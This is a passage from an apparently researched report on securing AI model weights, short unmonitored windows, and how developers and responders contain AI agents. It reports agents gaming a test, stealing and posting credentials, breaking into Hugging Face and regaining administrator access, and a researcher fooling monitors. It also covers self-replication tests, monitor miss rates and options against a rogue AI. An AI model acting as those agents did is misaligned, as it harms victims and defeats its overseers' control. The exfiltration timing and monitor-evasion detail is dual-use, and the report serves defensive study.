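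A forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a particular copy was in use, worked better. It takes a tenth of a second to add and survived further training of the model, but it was not tested against someone trying to remove it. A watermark can help investigators trace a leak and support a lawsuit, but it doesn't stop the thief from running the copy.

### What can leak without the weights

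Someone who cannot get the weights may still be able to imitate the model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Those answers leave through what Lampson called a legitimate channel, and customers have paid to receive them. Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs among the assets to protect for this reason. They suggest, for example, removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave.

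Training a model to imitate another is usually an imperfect substitute for stealing the original's weights. According to Brown and colleagues, models trained only on another model's answers typically perform much worse than the original. Outsiders can sometimes recover part of a model's weights exactly. In 2024, researchers obtained a model's final layer through its public interface, but that layer is a small fraction of the whole model.

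Even very small outputs can be useful, though. In one experiment in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, a small Claude model attempted a problem and then asked a larger one ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, so the replies totaled ten bits. On problems that only stronger models had solved, the small model then corrected 23% to 72% of its answers on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

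Those figures overstate how much the ten bits contributed. When the small model answered its own questions, it corrected nearly as many problems on several tests and more on a set of competition mathematics, so much of the improvement evidently came from checking its own work. The larger model could also see the correct solution when it replied. A fairer measure is the difference between the two arrangements. On geometry problems, the rate was 37% when the larger model answered and 28% when the small model did.

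Rinberg and colleagues propose using the method for defence. The most capable model would send out only yes or no, and a weaker model outside would write the full answers. Such a system could operate under an extremely tight limit on outgoing data, which would keep the weights very safe. It would not prevent harm from a false answer, because a false yes or no takes only one bit.

A developer's methods are also small enough to get past any limit. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examine the techniques and know-how that make models better. These insights are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories, unlike weights, which sit in one file. A brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways in which an insight could leak and conclude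 that technical controls alone are not enough. Their main recommendation is to divide the knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight.

A thief with the right insights would still need a great deal of computing power and data to train a model. But isolating the data centre would not protect those insights once an engineer had discussed them outside it.

### Copies that the limit never covered

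An outbound limit doesn't protect copies made before it existed or kept somewhere else. During training, developers save many versions of a model, and staff may move some of them for research. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though it says developers will probably confine them increasingly to data centres. RAND warns that a thief can take a less secure copy even when the main one is extremely well protected. OpenAI overlooked one of its own copies for six days after the Hugging Face attack.

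Redwood Research's proposal avoids much of this difficulty by having the developer build the data centre before training, while people and equipment can still come and go freely. Once training begins, nothing leaves except through the monitored cable, and guards search everyone who goes out. The weights are therefore subject to a limit from the start. A developer who adds the limit later has to show that no earlier copy escaped, which requires records of every place the weights have been.

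Isolation cannot protect weights that a developer has published. RAND excludes such models from its report because securing one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. The report also notes that one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time have leaked irreversibly. The sources it cites describe leaks of a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

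A developer can ask websites to remove a leaked file and can sue people who use it, but it cannot recall or switch off a copy on somebody else's disk.

Keeping a model's weights inside a data centre makes every other emergency measure stronger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using strong security to keep the weights there and then monitoring the data centre closely. If the security holds, inspectors know where every copy runs. An operator whose weights are secured this way also knows that switching off those machines will stop the model, as it did when OpenAI stopped its agents in July.

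Attackers can also misuse a model without copying its weights elsewhere. Redwood Research points out that intruders could run the model on the developer's own machines and take only its outputs. That could do serious harm, but the operator can stop it by isolating the machines, which would not stop anyone from using a stolen copy.

### What a stolen copy needs in order to run

Weights do nothing by themselves, but according to RAND, a thief who has them needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. In 2024, RAND estimated that the computing would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

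Running a stolen copy still requires computing power. The trillion-parameter model in the table takes up 500 gigabytes, so an operator would need at least seven accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. A government or large company could easily obtain these, and a criminal group could afford them. If the copy is heavily compressed, the thief must also repair it with further training before it is useful.

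A model that copied itself out without human help would have to arrange all of this itself. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides self-replication into obtaining money and computers, copying the weights out, starting the copy on new machines and keeping it running. The best of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each. The models could rent computers from cloud companies and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled with the identity checks that some services require and with setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

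Models have become far better at long technical tasks since then, so their failures in 2025 are weak evidence about current systems. The incidents of 2026 involved several of the skills needed for self-replication, though they were not tests of it. Agents opened accounts, took over other companies' machines and left programs running there. No public account of the incidents describes an agent copying its own weights to an outside computer. The agents were working to pass their tests, and a second copy of themselves would not have helped.

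If people steal the weights, the model needs none of these skills, because the thieves supply the computers and identities and have a strong reason to keep the copy running.

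## How much can happen in a short unmonitored window

An unmonitored window is a period when a system can act without any person or automated monitor checking in time to stop it. A window too short for copying a large model's weights can still be long enough for a worm to spread across the internet. Copying the weights over a gigabit connection takes about an hour, but in 2003 a worm infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet in ten minutes.

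### The fastest worm

The worm, called Slammer or Sapphire, began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It entered Microsoft database software through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed about six months earlier. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, reconstructed the outbreak from traffic logs, including those of an otherwise unused network that recorded every packet it received. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. With t in seconds, that is

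N(t) = N(0) × 2^(t/8.5).

At this rate, the number of infected machines would grow about 130-fold in one minute and almost 18,000-fold in two. Actual growth soon slowed because the worm's own traffic congested the networks it spread through. It still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all.

Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which Moore and colleagues consider a quick response. The blocking relieved the networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost all the vulnerable machines had been infected long before. Slammer carried nothing destructive, but the congestion it caused led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. Moore and colleagues thought that if a worm like it had stopped sending traffic after ten minutes, defenders would have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and might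 never have found many of the infected machines.

Slammer spread so fast partly because it fitted into a single 404-byte packet and did not have to wait for a reply. The number of machines infected by Code Red, a worm from 2001, doubled about every 37 minutes. If defenders took half an hour to react, a worm like Code Red would have infected about 75% more machines by then, while one like Slammer would already have finished spreading.

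### How fast human intruders move

Most intruders are after particular data or systems and don't try to infect as many machines as possible. CrowdStrike (2026), the security company that advised OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, measures their speed by breakout time, the period between first access and movement onto another system. For criminal groups it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, down from about 48 minutes a year earlier, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes another intrusion in which data began to leave within four minutes. Its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

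Defenders usually take much longer to notice. Google's Mandiant measures dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans working in IT jobs under false pretences. Mandiant says some intruders stay hidden longer by settling in network equipment that lacks the usual monitoring. In 52% of the cases it investigated, the victim found the first evidence itself.

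Mandiant also reports a median of 22 seconds between one group breaking in and another group receiving access, down from more than eight hours in 2022. But Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that this division of labour appeared in only 9% of the 2025 investigations. According to Kutscher, the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the short interval reflects preparation more than speed.

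Both companies sell faster detection, and their figures come from their own work, not from a random sample of intrusions. Dwell time also excludes undiscovered intrusions, so the true median is probably longer. Fourteen days is about 700 times as long as 29 minutes. The two figures come from different sets of cases, and one is a median while the other is an average, but better data would probably not close so large a gap.

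### How fast the agents moved in 2026

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) counts 17,613 actions by OpenAI's agents. The summary that Schneier reproduces dates the first to 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last to 14:14 on 13 July, an average of about 163 an hour. The pace varied. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) lists 1,135 actions on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July, when the agents averaged one every 11 seconds.

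These counts are a poor measure of how much the agents achieved. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. The total is also incomplete, because Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered. And because the total combines the work of many agents, it doesn't show how fast any one of them worked.

The agents organised themselves quickly. Wijk and colleagues found that within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the main message board and exchanged over a thousand messages. Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours they had a general method of cheating on the test.

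OpenAI gives times for the main steps of the break-in. On 11 July, an agent posted credentials on the message board 26 minutes after a Hugging Face server first disclosed them. Agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07. By 17:58 they had confirmed that their commands were running on several servers, and at 20:18 they obtained a key to the company's private network.

This isn't especially fast compared with typical breakout times. The average criminal group in CrowdStrike's figures reached a second system in 29 minutes, while the agents took almost two hours to confirm that they controlled several servers. The comparison is rough because the agents had to find previously unknown flaws, while many criminals log in with stolen credentials. Still, the July attack is better evidence that agents can sustain a broad attack for days than that they move faster than skilled people.

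The weekend timing probably helped them. The break-in began on a Saturday, as Slammer had, and the alert that eventually led OpenAI to stop its agents came on a Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### Effects that take seconds, hours or years

Sending a key or publishing a post takes only one short transmission, while the time needed to send model weights depends on the connection speed. To gain a foothold in another organisation, an agent has to complete a series of steps, many of which depend on the result of the previous one. Some effects also depend on other people or machines. For example, a malicious software package does nothing until a computer installs it.

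The table shows how much of each effect could be complete after 30 minutes. The figures for weights assume the 500-gigabyte model from the earlier calculations.

| Effect | Time needed | State after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Sending out a key or publishing a post | Seconds | Complete |
| Moving to a second machine | 27 seconds at the fastest, 29 minutes on average | Often complete |
| Spreading a worm as fast as Slammer | About 10 minutes | Complete |
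| Getting a malicious package to run on 15 outside systems | Under an hour in Anthropic's tests | Possibly under way |
| Gaining administrator access across another company's clusters | Under 13 hours at Hugging Face | At an early stage |
| Copying the weights at 1 billion bits per second | 67 minutes | 45% copied |
| Copying the weights under a one-year outbound limit | One year | Less than 0.01% copied |

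Some of these times could be much shorter. Compressing the weights first could cut the gigabit transfer to 17 minutes. The Hugging Face figure comes from a single attack, and agents that already knew about a flaw could skip much of the work.

Several short windows can also add up. If monitoring is down 1% of the time, about 14 minutes a day go unmonitored. A gigabit connection can carry 108 gigabytes in that time, so a thief who could resume the transfer in each gap would have the whole model in under five days. A single one-second gap is enough to steal a key.

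If an operator stops an agent after half an hour, the agent is unlikely to have taken over another company, but it may have posted a credential that saves the next intruder most of the work. The agents that regained administrator access at OpenAI on 19 July used files that other agents had left six days earlier.

### No records, late review and unanswered alerts

A window can exist because nobody keeps records, people review the records only later, or an alert goes off and nobody stops the system. The system can do the same harm in each case, but how much investigators can learn about it afterwards varies widely.

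Without records, investigators can use the length of the gap and the speed of the connection to calculate the most data that could have left. For anything more, they depend on evidence that someone else happened to keep. Kutscher gives the example of BRICKSTORM, malware that intruders install on network equipment. It has gone unnoticed for nearly 400 days, while organisations commonly delete their logs after 90. In such a case, investigators cannot determine how the intruders got in or identify everything they reached.

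Evidence held elsewhere can still be extensive, like the logs the agents left on the Modal application. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* used only public information to describe many previously unknown actions by the agents. But investigators who work from leftover traces cannot show that their list of actions is complete, because some actions may have left no surviving trace.

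When records exist but people read them later, investigators can usually establish what the system did, in what order and sometimes why, but they may learn it very late. Anthropic found its January incident in August, months after any harm had been done. The records also cover only what the logging system could record. Wijk and colleagues, for example, could not tell from theirs why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July.

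Reading only a sample weakens the evidence further. Suppose that reviewers pick a random tenth of all transcripts and that k transcripts show serious misbehaviour. The chance that they pick at least one of those is

1 − 0.9^k.

Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, so a one-in-ten sample would have had about a 52% chance of including at least one of those runs. If it had, it would probably have included only one or two. Sampling can help estimate how common a behaviour is, but it cannot rule out a rare one.

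Large volumes of records also take time to read. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 events and says it did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines. Until responders finish such an analysis, they may not know which credentials to cancel.

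An unanswered alert is the most useful evidence because it shows when somebody could have acted. Investigators can then separate the harm that a prompt response would have prevented from the harm already done by then.

According to OpenAI's records, agents became administrators of the package service at 20:15 on 26 June and created a lasting administrator account 13 minutes later. An alert came the next day, too late to prevent either action. However, the agents did not run commands through their add-ons until 29 June, so stopping the test when the alert came would have prevented that step and the crash on 4 July.

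The later alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later. In between, the agents read OpenAI's secrets (14:43 in the timeline), took control of an underlying server (15:59) and created another administrator account (16:48). Stopping the agents within half an hour of the alert would have prevented all three.

More records would not have closed either gap. In June, the responders already knew what the agents were doing and still let the run continue.

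### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. Before the attack, the company used them mainly on its internal coding agents and less on research. It has now extended them to training and testing for its most capable models, and aims to eventually cover every workload where a model has tools.

When a monitor finds something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged staff cannot rule out real trouble within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds, and tools to find and halt all tests of a given type at once.

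The pause rule matters at least as much as the monitoring. It requires responders to pause a run unless they have a reason to let it continue, which reverses the default in June. The rule still depends on people following it, including at weekends and during important tests.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have caught the relevant activity and paged its security team "more than a day" before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents reached the internet on 8 July and wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the attack, so the monitor is likely to look better on this case than on one OpenAI knows less well.

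Even if the estimate is right, an earlier page might not have prevented everything. A Hugging Face server first disclosed credentials at 04:38 on 11 July. A page exactly one day earlier would have come about 20 hours after agents began running commands on the Modal customer's application, and after they had started storing files in the Organization 1 account. But "more than a day" could also mean two or three days, and a prompt pause then would have stopped those intrusions too.

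Anthropic previously monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. On 31 August, it announced that it now intervenes earlier by using a classifier, a program that sorts actions into allowed and suspicious, to monitor its internal cyber tests as they run. If a model tries aggressively to probe or escape its environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

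Anthropic has added a similar classifier to its higher-risk training environments, and some of these environments remain paused until staff can check them or a newer version is ready. It also asks outside testers to monitor their runs continuously and end any that go beyond their permitted scope. For most other work by its own agents, Anthropic has expanded what it calls offline monitoring, so review still comes after the action. Some of the most autonomous agents also work in sandboxes or under a classifier.

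Blocking an action before it happens reduces the window to zero for actions that the classifier recognises and leaves it unchanged for the rest. In the trials that Axios described, an Anthropic monitor missed half of the simulated attacks entirely. That was a different system, but the result is a reason not to assume that real-time blocking catches every attack.

Automatic blocking also disrupts legitimate work when it is wrong. Moore and colleagues noted that Slammer was easy to filter because it used a type of traffic that few important services needed. They thought that if it had spread through ordinary web traffic, filtering could have done more harm than the worm. A false alarm in a cyber test usually interrupts only one run, so laboratories can use a sensitive classifier there. A company that relies on agents to run a live service may be less willing to let a program stop them.

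### What these delays still permit

OpenAI's two targets add up to an hour from when the monitor first finds something. A shutdown within that hour would have stopped the agents at Hugging Face early. It would probably also stop an agent before it could build the kind of access that took many hours in July, though faster models will shrink that margin.

An unmonitored hour is too long on an unrestricted gigabit connection, which could carry 90% of the 500-gigabyte model in that time, or three full copies compressed to one bit per parameter. Under the one-year outbound limit, only about 57 megabytes could leave, which is roughly 0.01% of the weights but enough for about 140,000 copies of the Slammer worm.

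People cannot respond in time to an effect that takes seconds. Moore and colleagues concluded in 2003 that defences against fast worms had to be automatic, and the same applies to an agent that can publish a key with one command. The alternative is to remove the opportunity before the agent starts. Anthropic now asks outside testers to give agents no internet access by default, to check this before every test, and to keep the keys to its models outside the test environment. If an agent has no way to read a key, it cannot publish it, regardless of how long it goes unmonitored.

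## What response plans require after isolation

Security agencies treat disconnection as one step in removing an intruder, with work before and after it. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in a network monitoring product and used it to enter US government agencies and companies. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, issued in May 2021, told affected federal agencies to expect three to five days without the internet. They had to trace the intruder before disconnecting, and they could not reconnect until they had rebuilt much of what the intruder had touched.

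### The order of an eviction

In simplified form, CISA's sequence is:

1. Work out which systems trust one another, which credentials the compromised server held and what those credentials could open.
2. Cut the network off from the internet.
3. Replace the master key that the network uses to issue login tickets. Staff must do this twice, because the system also remembers the previous key.
4. Delete the malware, reload trusted software on network equipment and rebuild the machines that the intruder altered.
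5. Change all passwords, keys and tokens, and clean the connected cloud services.
6. Restart every machine, check that each step is complete and reconnect once senior leaders are confident in the result.

CISA wanted agencies to complete every step, in order, across the whole network. An intruder who keeps one working credential or one infected machine can use it to get back into the rest of the network, much as OpenAI's agents regained access with a stolen signing key.

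CISA accepted that an agency able to identify every compromised machine and account could take only those offline. But it warned that an intruder with many stolen credentials looks much like an ordinary user, which means few agencies could be sure they had found everything that was compromised.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) gives general advice from NIST, the US standards institute. In the recovery stage, which follows containment and eradication, staff return systems to normal operation and confirm that they work. Most responses took a day or two when NIST published the previous version in 2012, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

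Nelson and colleagues also tell responders to check backups for signs of compromise before restoring from them. They say responders may need to replace the hardware if the intruder is very skilled and its methods are only partly known. Responders should look for traces on other likely targets as well as the known ones, because an incident can continue indefinitely on a target they haven't checked.

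None of this guidance comes from controlled trials, but OpenAI's clean-up of 5 July is an example of what it warns against. Responders rebuilt the package service before they understood how the agents were using it.

### Disconnecting too early or too late

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory by agencies in five countries, lists the ways hasty action backfires. Responders who start repairs before collecting evidence can lose the contents of a computer's memory, which may be the only record of what the intruder ran. Intruders who are suddenly blocked also learn that someone has noticed them, and may then hide their tracks, switch to another server or do something more destructive, such as setting off ransomware. Resetting a few passwords early often achieves little, because the intruder probably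 has others.

Some organisations let an intruder continue inside a sandbox so that they can watch, but Nelson and colleagues warn that this delay can be dangerous because the intruder may gain more access or reach other systems. They advise consulting lawyers before trying it. OpenAI's agents gained more access and reached other systems in the hours between the alert of 19 July and the shutdown.

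The case for waiting is much weaker when the intruder is the operator's own AI. A human spy who notices a block can try again from another computer, but a model that has stopped running can't change its plans. Much of the evidence is also in the operator's logs of the model's commands and reasoning. The operator can usually preserve the rest by cutting the network connection and copying the machine's memory before a shutdown erases it. OpenAI's new rule, to pause when in doubt, therefore seems right for a developer's own agents.

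As a victim, Hugging Face was in a different position. It could not stop the models attacking it, so it faced the usual choice between watching them and revealing that it had noticed them. A developer whose model was running on somebody else's computers would face the same choice.

Operators can reduce the delay by deciding in advance who may act. Nelson and colleagues suggest letting security software quarantine a machine automatically, and authorising internet and cloud providers to contain some kinds of attack without asking first. An AI developer could make similar arrangements with the companies whose services its agents use.

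### Reversing the five kinds of lasting effect

NIST's examples of eradication are deleting malware, disabling accounts and fixing flaws. These steps work well for code and credentials, but they do not recover a copied file, withdraw a message or correct a model's training. The table applies the same reasoning to all five kinds of lasting effect.

| Lasting effect | What reverses it | Who can do it | What remains |
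|---|---|---|---|
| Copied data or weights | Deleting every copy | Whoever holds each copy, sometimes under a court order | Whatever people have already learned or passed on |
| Credentials and accounts | Cancelling and replacing them | The service that issued them | Anything done with them beforehand |
| Code on other machines | Deleting it or rebuilding the machine | The machine's owner, or police with a court's permission | Damage the code has done and data it has sent |
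| Messages and files | Deleting them before anyone acts on them | The platform or the owner of the files | Actions that people or agents have taken |
| Changes to later models | Returning to weights saved before the exposure, or training again | The developer of the later model | What the model did in use, and any copies that others hold |

Responders can't retrieve copied data, but they can sometimes make the copy worthless. A stolen password, for example, has no value once its owner changes it. No similar fix exists for a stolen private conversation, so the main remedy is to notify the person it belongs to, who can then take precautions. Deletion is hard to verify because someone who deletes one copy may have kept another.

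Responders may find it difficult to decide how many credentials to replace. CISA told agencies to treat every credential seen on a compromised machine as at risk, and every system that the associated accounts later entered as compromised. For an AI agent, this means starting with every credential it could have read. A list of only those it is known to have used would be much shorter and would miss any it had passed on.

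Responders must decide what to do about code on each machine. CISA advised rebuilding any computer that the intruder had altered, but allowed agencies to keep one whose data the intruder had only read. The AI's developer can report code on someone else's computer and offer help, but generally has no right to remove it. After SolarWinds, CISA could order federal civilian agencies to act, as it did in *Mitigate SolarWinds Orion Code Compromise* (2020), but could only encourage private companies to follow the same steps.

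Ordinary security guidance helps least with messages an AI has already sent. CISA's closest instruction is to review compromised mailboxes and undo unwanted changes, which does not address a message that another agent may read as an order. Responders would need to find out who or what read each message before it disappeared, and then examine what those readers did. The platform that hosts the message often has the only record of who or what read it, as GitHub may have had after the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

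Effects on training are the hardest to check. METR (2026), in a review of Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risks, lists poisoning the training data of future models among the eight routes to harm that Anthropic considered. The obvious remedy is to return to a version of the weights saved before the bad material entered training and continue from there without it. But the developer then has to infer from tests whether the unwanted tendency has gone, because a newly trained model has no known good copy to compare it with. CISA, by contrast, could tell agencies to compare the software on their network equipment with a known good copy from the manufacturer.

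### If a model were running outside its developer's control

All these remedies assume that the AI has stopped. No public account describes a model that copied itself beyond its developer's reach, so studies of that case rely on analysis and judgement rather than observation.

METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) considers an early form of the problem. It defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's summary of the conclusions in its *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or made one that would survive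 a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down.

METR based this partly on its own tests and partly on what the companies told it. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent. Over several weeks inside Anthropic, a METR researcher playing a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Since current models have to do their hardest reasoning in writing, METR thought it would be very hard for them to do the same.

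OpenAI's experience two months later fits this judgement and its conditions. Its agents did not survive a determined shutdown, but they had operated for weeks while nobody was investigating them seriously. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months". The assessment covered models from early 2026, so it is weak evidence about the models companies are using in December. It is also weak evidence about a copy on computers the company cannot reach.

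*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines the far worse case in which an AI has spread across the world's computers, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. It considers only measures with global reach that the United States might take alone and at short notice.

The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below them. The peak field could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field to a tenth, and data centres may offer similar protection. One explosion would produce a strong field over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Vermeer thinks it is practically impossible to know the effect on real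 equipment without trying it. The pulse might do more harm to the power grid that people depend on than to the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike. If the targets were few and known, cutting their power would be better.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but probably incomplete. Vermeer looks at three ways to do it:

- Stopping the system that routes traffic between networks would require control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of which are probably outside the United States.
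- Stopping the system that turns website names into numerical addresses looks easier, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies would keep many lookups working for about a day, though, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- Physically disconnecting the network would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links.

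Any of these could disrupt banking, public safety and industrial control systems. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each machine and coordinate that work without the internet.

Vermeer's remaining option is to release other AI tools against the rogue one, either to use up the computing power it needs or to find and delete it. These tools would have an advantage because they could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computing power. Vermeer thinks they are relatively more likely to work but highly speculative. People might also be unable to control a tool with enough freedom to defeat the rogue AI.

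The paper concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should coordinate before a crisis and that prevention is therefore most important. Vermeer calls the analysis preliminary. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, so it doesn't show that responders would fail against an AI that had reached only a few known sites.

Planning exercises point to more basic gaps. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, which simulated a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants playing senior US officials found they first needed to know who was responsible. Hugging Face had the same problem in July. IST ran exercises in 2025 on a loss of control at an AI laboratory and concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

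### Duties to victims and regulators

The owners of affected systems have to do much of the clean-up, so they need to hear about the incident quickly. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to notify affected third parties as laws and contracts require, and to set up a way for outsiders to report attacks coming from the organisation's own systems. Such a reporting channel is particularly useful for AI developers, because a victim may notice an escaped agent before its operator does. Sometimes the operator notices first, as Anthropic found when it contacted its models' victims.

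US states have begun to set deadlines for reports to the authorities. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours.

These deadlines can help officials understand a pattern of incidents, but they are a slow way to protect victims. An intruder may need only minutes to use a stolen credential. Neither deadline would have helped Hugging Face, which had shut the agents out before OpenAI knew they were its own. Anthropic told its victims within about three days of identifying its first three incidents, well within California's limit.

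After the July attack, a U.S. House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. IST notes that the companies and the UK institute disclosed very different amounts of detail, and asks what a standard disclosure form should contain.

The European Union may go further. On 2 August, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by then, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission was also hiring 38 more people for its AI Office and could interview company staff during investigations (Fortune, 2026). Later in August, it sent questions to more than 30 AI companies, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety,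 transparency measures*.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. If the Commission finds that a company broke the Act, it can fine the company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

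The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources believe the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such research. If it does not, a developer could break into another organisation's systems during a test without breaching the Act, although the victim might still have a claim under other laws.
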